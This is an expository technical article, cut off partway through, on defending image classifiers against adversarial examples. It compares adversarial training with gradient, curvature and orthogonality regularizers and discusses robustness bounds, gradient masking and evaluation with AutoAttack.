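# Gradient, curvature and orthogonality regularizers as cheaper alternatives to adversarial training

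## Adversarial training and the cost of its inner attack

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an accurate network put it in the wrong class. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a network that correctly classifies 84% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, but 0% once an attacker has altered them.

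The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and trains it on the attacked images. It has held up better than almost any other defense. It also takes a lot of computation, because the attack has to run on every batch of images. Several research groups have therefore looked for a penalty or constraint that would give ordinary training the same effect with less computation.

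### Perturbation budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the definition of an adversarial example that most of the field uses. If a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class, another image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier assigns z to a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

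The distance between x and z depends on which norm measures the change δ = z − x. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity limit of ε lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once, each by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit caps their combined size, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

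Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why L-infinity budgets are given in 255ths. If a pixel's red value is 120, a budget of 1/255 allows values from 119 to 121, 4/255 allows 116 to 124, and 8/255 allows 112 to 128, which is about 3% of the full range in either direction. Each change is small, but an attack can change every color value in the image. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 has 150,528.

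Perturbation budgets in different norms cannot be converted exactly. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the dataset's customary L2 budget of 0.5. That L2 budget includes all L-infinity perturbations only if they are no larger than about 2.3/255, but it also lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, which no ordinary L-infinity budget would allow.

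### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over the training images. The loss L is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training puts in its place the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

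Here y is the correct label of x. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this min-max form to describe attacks and defenses together. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so all practical versions of adversarial training approximate it, differing mainly in how much computation they need.

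The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. A forward pass runs the image through the network and yields the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Where the derivative is positive, raising the value raises the loss, and where it is negative, lowering it does. FGSM moves every value by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

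δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, no attack could do better than a single step based on the gradient at the clean image. Real losses are curved, so the best direction at the clean image may not be the best one farther away.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, copes with the bending by taking smaller steps of size α and computing the gradient afresh before each:

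δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε)

The projection clips any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge, and also keeps it a valid pixel value. In the earlier example of the pixel at 120, suppose the attack is PGD-3, which takes three steps, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 3/255. A random start puts the pixel at 122. The first gradient is positive there, so the step takes it to 125, and clipping returns it to 124. The other pixels have also moved by then, and the second gradient for this pixel may be negative, which would bring it to 121. If the third is positive, the pixel ends at 124. FGSM would have moved it straight to 124 or 116 based on the first gradient alone.

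### What a batch costs

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass to compute the loss on a batch of images and one backward pass to compute the derivative with respect to the weights. A PGD-k training step first runs a k-step attack, with one forward and one backward pass per attack step, and then trains on the result with two more passes, for a total of 2 + 2k. FGSM training, which uses one attack step, takes 4 passes, PGD-3 takes 8, and the 10-step attack that is common on CIFAR-10 takes 22.

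Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this slowdown on eight V100 GPUs with Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. An ordinary batch took 0.75 seconds and a PGD-3 batch took 2.94 seconds, or 3.9 times as long, close to the factor of 4 expected from the number of passes.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts arithmetic operations, since some passes need more arithmetic than others. A normal backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes, but one inside the attack takes about as much as a single forward pass because it needs only the gradient for the image. The paper's own recipe used ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, which weighs accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Each batch took as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, nine times the 3 needed for ordinary training.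 The same accounting would put plain PGD-3 at three times the arithmetic of ordinary training. This is somewhat less than the measured time ratio, which the simple count of passes predicts better, at least for that network and those machines.

Taking fewer attack steps reduces the computation needed for adversarial training, but it also weakens the attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, point out that a network trained against too weak an attack often ends up with a highly convoluted loss surface around each training image. Gradients on such a surface mislead a short attack, so it fails even though a stronger attack can still find adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and with single-step attacks it can begin abruptly in the middle of training.

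Adversarial training can itself be modified to need less compute. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained for most of the schedule on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with PGD-3. Using one step instead of three in the long first stage halved the compute and left accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack unchanged at 52.5%. Methods meant to use less compute than adversarial training therefore also compete with these modified versions, though most comparisons in the literature are with the plain version.

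### Why weak attacks flatter a defense

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a specified attack has perturbed them within a specified budget. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed. With a weak attack, the bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein tested one published CIFAR-10 defense with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) of 93.5%. An improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 89.5%, and the same attack with a different loss function reduced it to 0%.

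The cross-entropy loss is part of the problem. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein took a defense whose gradients were zero almost everywhere, divided its scores by a constant, and found that plain PGD became far more effective. Their replacement loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

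AutoAttack, the test they built, combines four attacks:

- PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that starts large and halves when progress stalls;
- the same adaptive PGD on the ratio loss, aimed in turn at the nine most plausible wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

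An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail, and the attacks need no tuning for the network under test. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of several defenses fell to roughly zero. That of the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

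Gradient regularizers need this kind of test more than most defenses do. They make the input gradient small or steady, and FGSM and PGD rely on that gradient, so a network that withstands those two attacks may be robust or may only be masking its gradients. AutoAttack was not available before 2020, so robust accuracies in earlier papers are best read as upper bounds. They are probably a few points too high for properly done adversarial training and possibly much further off for other methods.

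### The figures to beat

The normal setup on ImageNet is still to train against PGD-3 at 4/255 and evaluate with AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses this setup for all four of its main models. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255. RobustBench is the standard leaderboard for both datasets. When Bunzel (2026) surveyed it in July for *VanillaBench*, its newest entries were from 2024.

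| Benchmark and budget | Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, as retested in 2020 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of RobustBench, from Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | A 2019 network, tested by Croce and Hein | 63.4% | 27.6% |
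| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B with PGD-3, from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of RobustBench, from Bunzel | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Much of the rise came from data and scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, most of them images from generative models, and Wang and colleagues on a web collection of more than a billion pictures. A regularizer tested with only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training images should not be compared with either result. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairer comparison, using results from training without additional data: 44.0% for the original method, then 53.1% with TRADES, 57.2%, 60.1%, and 61.1% for their own network.

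Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each RobustBench model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A substitute that lost less clean accuracy could be worth using even if it were slightly less robust.

The right ceiling for accuracy under attack is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had defeated their best network. From the answers, they estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, because some images no longer match their labels after a perturbation of 8/255. Three people are a small sample, but the team's scaling laws for adversarial training also level off at about 90%.

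### Three cheaper routes

Gradient penalties add the size of the input gradient to the training loss, so small changes to the pixels have little effect on the loss. Penalties on curvature or departures from local linearity limit how much that gradient changes within the budget, so the gradient at the clean image still approximates the nearby loss well. Orthogonality constraints, introduced for this purpose with Parseval networks, keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so no layer can greatly increase the distance between two inputs.

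Gradient, curvature and orthogonality regularizers are commonly thought to match adversarial training only when perturbations are small. Testing this requires knowing how much of the inner attack's computation each method saves, and the perturbation size at which its robust accuracy begins to fall below that of adversarial training.

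## What a small gradient guarantees, and why the perturbation size matters

The input gradient describes the loss only at the clean image, while an attacker can choose any point within the perturbation budget. For a tiny budget, the gradient predicts the attacker's best result almost exactly, so a small gradient means a robust network. The prediction gets worse as the budget grows, and eventually how the gradient changes matters more than its size. Calculus gives a rough estimate of the budget at which this happens.

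### The first-order worst case

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at an image x with its correct label held fixed, and g for the input gradient at x. The first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss near x as a linear function:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ

The product g · δ multiplies the change in each pixel value by the derivative for that value and adds up the results. The attacker wants the largest total that the budget allows.

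With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change each value independently by up to ε. The loss rises most when value i moves by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which adds ε|gᵢ|. The total increase over the image is ε‖g‖₁, and the perturbation that achieves it is the FGSM step. With an L2 budget, ε limits the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g · δ by ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the attacker reaches this bound by moving a distance ε along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

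Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

If each of the 3,072 derivatives of the loss at a CIFAR-10 image is either +0.01 or −0.01, the L1 norm of the gradient is 30.72, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. If random noise instead moves each value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about 0.017.

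If the gradient is instead concentrated in one input value, with a derivative of 0.554 there and zero everywhere else, its L2 norm is still 0.554, so an L2 penalty treats the two gradients alike. But an L-infinity attacker can now raise the loss by only 0.017, because that value can move by only 8/255. The L1 norm and the possible loss increase both fall by a factor of about 55, so a defense against L-infinity attacks should penalize the L1 norm.

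The choice of norm seems to matter less in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with each penalty and found that the average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional whichever penalty they used, so reducing one also reduced the other. Apparently the gradients of these networks are spread over many pixels in much the same way.

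The expansion also connects gradient penalties to adversarial training. Suppose the training loss gives equal weight to a clean image and to its attacked version. Putting in the first-order worst case gives

½ ℓ(x) + ½ ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2) ‖g‖\*

where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm. For small enough ε, then, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images amounts to adding an L1 gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Training on attacked images alone would double the weight.

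In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with gradient penalties and networks trained on seven-step PGD attacks had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and the average gradient norm alone predicted how vulnerable a network was. This is good evidence for the first-order approximation, but the test attacks could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size.

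Image size matters too. They proved that in common feedforward networks with freshly initialized weights, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same L-infinity budget would do about seven times as much first-order damage. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 pixels, the growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularization. A budget of 4/255 on ImageNet is therefore not necessarily an easier test than 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

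### Where curvature takes over

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the gradient changes:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them, ν, belongs to the direction in which the loss bends upward most sharply. For a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε, the gradient term adds at most ε‖g‖ to the loss and the curvature term adds at most ½νε². (From here on, ‖g‖ means the L2 norm unless another is named.)

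The first of these limits grows in proportion to the budget and the second with its square. They are equal when ε‖g‖ = ½νε², which gives

ε = 2‖g‖/ν

Below this budget, the gradient can increase the loss more than the curvature can, and the reverse is true above it. With ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 10, the crossover is at 0.2. A penalty that halves the gradient without changing the curvature lowers the worst-case loss at every budget, but it also moves the crossover to 0.1, so the gradient is the larger contributor over a smaller range of budgets.

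Suppose the loss can rise by c before the prediction changes. Taken separately, the gradient term stays below c only if ‖g‖ < c/ε, and the curvature term only if ν < 2c/ε². Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 therefore makes the limit on the gradient four times smaller and the limit on the curvature sixteen times smaller. This is the simplest reason to expect gradient penalties to fall behind adversarial training as the perturbation size grows, unless they also reduce the curvature.

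The loss of an ordinary network is strongly curved at the perturbation sizes people care about. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Single-step FGSM left its accuracy at 38.0%, while 20-step PGD reduced it to 0.2%. With a linear loss, the two figures would have matched. After 20 more epochs of training on adversarial examples, the same network scored 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD, so one step was nearly as effective as twenty. The large eigenvalues of its Hessian had also shrunk sharply.

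### A lower bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the quadratic expansion into a bound on robustness. They considered a two-class classifier, which errs once the loss reaches a threshold t. For the cross-entropy loss, t is log 2, about 0.69, where both classes have probability one half. The loss gap c = t − ℓ(x) is how far the loss has to rise. Let r be the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that raises it that far.

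The proof of the lower bound takes only two steps. Since r closes the gap, the gradient and curvature terms together must add at least c. Neither can exceed its limit, so

‖g‖‖r‖ + ½ν‖r‖² ≥ c

Solving this quadratic inequality for ‖r‖ gives

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/‖g‖, its value for a linear loss. The table gives the bound for a loss gap of 0.5.

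| Curvature ν | Bound with ‖g‖ = 1 | Bound with ‖g‖ = 0.5 | Bound with ‖g‖ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.618 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.270 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.0905 | 0.0951 | 0.1 |

If the loss is linear, halving the gradient doubles the guaranteed distance. With curvature ν = 1, it increases the distance by about 50%, at ν = 10 by about 17%, and at ν = 100 by only 5%. Removing the gradient at ν = 100 raises the bound only from 0.0905 to 0.1, because curvature alone can close the gap at a distance of √(2c/ν). Reducing the curvature from 100 to 10 while leaving the gradient at 1 does far more, multiplying the bound by about 2.6.

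The crossover point explains the pattern. With ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 1, it lies at 2, far beyond the bound of 0.414, so the gradient term closes most of the gap. At ν = 100, it lies at 0.02, well inside the bound of 0.0905, so the curvature term closes most of it. The two terms contribute equally at ν = 4‖g‖²/c, which is 8 in this example.

This lower bound could be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the gradient g is parallel to the direction of greatest curvature u, so that an attacker can exploit both in full. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived an upper bound by considering a perturbation along u. It has the same form, with |g · u| in place of ‖g‖, so the two bounds are equal when g and u are parallel. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between g and u averaged 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.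 The lower bound is therefore fairly realistic, especially for robust networks.

The L2 bound also gives a loose bound for L-infinity perturbations. A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε has an L2 norm of at most ε√d, so dividing the L2 bound by √d gives a safe L-infinity distance. For CIFAR-10 that means dividing by about 55, which is usually much too cautious.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the quadratic expansion holds out to the perturbation r. The gradient g and Hessian H are computed at the clean image, and both may be very different a short distance away.

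### Three conditions for robustness

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid that assumption by working with ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. For a loss with bounded curvature, ω(ε) is at most half the largest curvature times ε². The definition also applies to losses with sharp corners, where second derivatives don't exist.

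Their loss is the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class, minus the probability of the correct class. It is negative when the prediction is correct and reaches zero at the decision boundary, so the loss gap is simply the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. No perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction if

ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε) ≤ loss gap

The condition works in any norm, as long as the gradient is measured in the dual norm. They also prove a simpler bound, the loss gap divided by the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is its steepest slope anywhere. This bound doesn't use the gradient at the individual image, so a single steep region far from any real image can make it useless.

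From the condition they read off three things that together are sufficient for robustness:

- the loss gap should be large;
- the gradient of the loss should be small;
- the error of the linear approximation should be small.

Ordinary training already widens the gap, and a gradient penalty addresses the second item. Nothing in the penalty's definition addresses the third, although Finlay and Oberman argue that computing the penalty with finite differences, as they do, helps indirectly.

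Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show how much the third condition depends on the budget. For an ordinary network, they estimated ω(0.5) at 1.80 in the L2 norm. A lead in probability cannot exceed 1, so the condition fails for every image at that budget, however small its gradient. A network with a weak gradient penalty had an average gradient norm of 0.58, with ω at 0.08 for a budget of 0.5 and at 0.50 for a budget of 1.0. An image with the average gradient therefore needs a lead of 0.37 at the smaller budget, which is easy to reach, but an impossible 1.08 at the larger one. A penalty ten times as strong brought ω(1.0) down to 0.05, similar to the 0.06 of a network adversarially trained at 8/255. A strong enough gradient penalty can therefore flatten the loss as a side effect, but in this case clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 80%.

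These figures are estimates because nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman sampled it and extrapolated to unseen extreme values. The resulting bound is sometimes wrong. For one CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 8/255, it put the error rate under attack at no more than 55.3%, but actual attacks reached 58.7%.

A second result of theirs explains where the squared gradient penalty comes from. Adversarial training gives the attacker a hard budget. They replace it with a price, so that a perturbation of size s is always allowed but costs s²/(2δ), where δ sets how cheap large perturbations are. If the curvature is never more than C, the attacker's net gain is at most

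s‖g‖\* + ½Cs² − s²/(2δ)

When δ is less than 1/C, this expression has a maximum of (λ/2)‖g‖\*², where λ = δ/(1 − δC). Training with a squared gradient penalty of weight λ/2 therefore minimizes an upper bound on a version of the adversarial training loss.

This guarantee has the same weakness as the others. If C is 100, δ has to be below 0.01. Above that, the penalty on perturbation size no longer limits the attack, so there is no bound. The maximum also occurs at s = λ‖g‖\*, so the perturbation that the gradient penalty represents shrinks as training shrinks the gradient, while adversarial training keeps using the full budget. Finlay and Oberman see the lack of a fixed size as an advantage, since a hard budget ignores adversarial examples just outside it. But without a fixed size, no single value of λ corresponds to a budget such as 8/255.

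### How confidence can hide the gradient

A network can have a small gradient because its answers are stable, or merely because it is extremely confident. A linear classifier with two classes shows the difference. It computes a score, or logit, z = w · x + b for an image x, and gives the correct class a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The decision boundary, where z = 0, is a distance z/‖w‖ from the image.

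Suppose a linear classifier has ‖w‖ = 1 and the logit for some image is 2, so the image is at a distance of 2 from the boundary. The gradient of the cross-entropy has a norm of (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class, or about 0.12. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the boundary and every predicted class unchanged, but it raises the logit to 20. The probability of the wrong class is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the norm of the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The norm that a gradient penalty is meant to reduce has fallen by a factor of nearly six million, yet the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

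| Weights multiplied by | Logit | Gradient norm | Loss gap | First-order estimate of the distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.69 | 34 million | 2 |

The top row shows that shrinking the weights also reduces the gradient without improving robustness, because the loss gap shrinks too. Finlay and Oberman point out both ways of getting a small gradient without making the model more robust. Their Lipschitz bound doesn't overstate robustness when the weights are larger. The steepest slope of the scaled-up loss is 10, so the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.07.

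The estimate in the bottom row is still far off after adding the curvature at the clean image. That curvature is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the formula from the quadratic expansion gives a distance of roughly 2,600. The loss is almost flat around the image and bends sharply only near the boundary, where the curvature reaches 25. This is why ω has to cover the whole perturbation budget.

Whether training can exploit this depends on how many training images the network misclassifies. On a misclassified image, larger weights make the gradient larger. For a logit of −2, for example, multiplying the weights by 10 raises the gradient's norm from 0.88 to 10. The penalty therefore discourages scaling up the weights while the network still makes many mistakes on its training images, but large networks often end up making almost none.

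### Gradient masking in practice

A tiny gradient doesn't by itself stop FGSM or L-infinity PGD, because both use only the gradient's signs. These attacks fail when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, came across this in networks with no defense. They had trained classifiers to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, and the task was so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one image the two logits were about 49 and −49, which gave the wrong class a probability of around 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient came out as exactly zero. A similar image with logits of about 18.5 and −18 gave a usable gradient.

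The measured robustness became implausibly high. One of their networks, a ResNet-20, kept 100% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss at every budget they tried, including 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. They then changed the loss to the difference between the two logits, which is the numerator of Croce and Hein's ratio loss, because the full ratio needs at least three classes. With that loss, the same attack reduced accuracy to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

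An earlier case involved a deliberate defense, defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The network learns to produce larger logits to compensate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute logits for an image of a handwritten digit summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. The attack that the defense was meant to stop succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by 100 again, and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

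Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. They also considered robustness to only very small perturbations to be masking, because the gradients no longer reveal the direction of attack but the adversarial examples remain.

Their evidence comes from FGSM training at two budgets, 0.15 and 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They attacked each network directly with FGSM, and also with adversarial examples made on a substitute, a separate network trained to imitate it. After training at 0.15, the direct attack at 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time and the substitute's examples 39%. The attack that couldn't use the network's gradients did better than the one that could, so those gradients were misleading. After training at 0.3, both attacks succeeded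 about 1% of the time at 0.3, while at 0.4 the direct attack succeeded 30% of the time and the substitute's examples 10%. The experiment is small and uses only single-step attacks, but it suggests that a defense has to work at every perturbation size up to the attacker's limit.

### What ReLU networks hide

Masking can also come from the network's architecture. Most image classifiers have used the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into a huge number of regions and the logits are linear functions of the pixels within each one. The gradient of a logit is therefore constant inside a region and changes abruptly at the border.

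The gradient at the clean image therefore describes only the region that contains it. For example, the loss 100 · max(0, x − 0.01), for a single input x, has first and second derivatives of zero at x = 0. The quadratic expansion there is constant, but the loss reaches 0.5 at x = 0.015. Finlay and Oberman give this as the reason a small gradient guarantees so little in a ReLU network. PGD that starts at x = 0 will not move, as with the overconfident classifier, although here the arithmetic is accurate.

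The Hessian at the image also misses changes outside the image's region. Inside a region, the second derivatives of the logits are zero, so any curvature in the loss comes from the formula that turns logits into a loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured curvature over a distance. They computed the gradient at the image and at a point a distance h away in a chosen direction, then divided the difference by h. If the step is large enough to cross several regions, the difference includes the jumps in gradient between them. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.005 would show no change in slope, while a step of 0.02 would show a change of 100. The right step therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

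Smooth activations remove the jumps in the gradient but don't limit how fast it can change. A smooth function can follow the same bend arbitrarily closely if its second derivative is very large over a very narrow interval.

### Tests that expose masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not depend on masking. The paper lists warning signs, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded into a long checklist. The most useful tests for a gradient regularizer are these:

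- **Gradient-free attacks.** An attacker who can see the gradients can also ignore them, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well as those that only query the network. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably masked. Adversarial examples made on a similar undefended network provide another check of this kind.
- **Random search.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that PGD has missed.
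- **More steps.** PGD with many steps should beat a single step, and doubling the number should eventually stop making a difference. At 8/255 this can take anywhere from under 100 steps to 1,000.
- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, so accuracy above the level of guessing means that the attack isn't working. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should reach zero.
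- **A different loss.** Dividing the logits by a constant, or attacking the difference between them, should not make PGD much stronger.

Different tests catch different failures. Running the attack for more steps would not have exposed the ballot classifier, because an attack with a zero gradient never moves, but larger budgets exposed it immediately. In another network that Mahmood and colleagues tested, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 17% at 4/255 to 65% at 16/255, which is impossible if the attack works properly. When the attack used the logit difference as its loss, accuracy was zero at both budgets.

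Gradient-free attacks have weaknesses too. They can need more than 100,000 queries for an image, and they do badly against networks that make random choices while classifying. Those that rely on the network's confidence also have nothing to guide the search where the network's output is completely flat.

Passing all the tests still doesn't prove robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defenses would pass it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the five original warning signs as a complete test. They examine defenses that add random noise to the network and argue that the signs don't cover every kind of masking. Carlini and colleagues advise working out why existing attacks might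 fail against a particular defense, then designing one that avoids the problem. For a gradient penalty, that means at least an attack on logit differences, with enough steps and random starting points to escape any flat region around the clean image.

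## Penalizing the input gradient

Penalties on the input gradient are about twenty years older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, used one to make a neural network more accurate on characters it had not seen in training. To keep small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output, they added a term to the training loss that measures this sensitivity. They called the method double backpropagation and published a second paper on it in 1992.

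### From generalization to defense

After the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013, several researchers proposed a gradient penalty as a defense. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), they had trouble computing the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights, which training with this penalty requires. Some penalized the gradient of each layer separately instead.

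In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived the dual-norm penalty from the min-max problem of adversarial training. Instead of computing the penalty, they trained on images shifted by the perturbation that the first-order expansion predicts to be worst. Their gradient regularization was therefore single-step adversarial training in practice, and they estimated that it would roughly double the training time.

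The version for L2 budgets made networks more accurate on clean images. On MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, it reduced one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a small convolutional network's error from 12.93% to 12.28%. To measure robustness, Lyu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the MNIST images, and the MNIST network's error under noise fell from 2.42% to 1.29%. They did not run an adversarial attack, which would have been a much harder test.

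They also argued that a small gradient keeps the curvature small. If the Hessian is approximately the gradient times its own transpose, the second-order term for a step of length σ is σ²‖g‖²/2, which shrinks along with the gradient. But this approximation ignores the second derivatives of the network's output probabilities, which can matter a great deal. For the linear classifier of the previous section, with a logit of 2 and weights of norm 1, the true curvature is 0.105, while the approximation gives 0.014. This argument alone is therefore not enough reason to rely on a gradient penalty to control curvature.

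### How double backpropagation works

For an image classifier, double backpropagation usually minimizes the cross-entropy plus a multiple of the squared input gradient:

ℓ(x) + λ‖g‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A training step goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the loss ℓ(x).
2. A backward pass continues through the network to the pixels and yields the input gradient g. The software records the operations of this pass as well as those of the forward pass.
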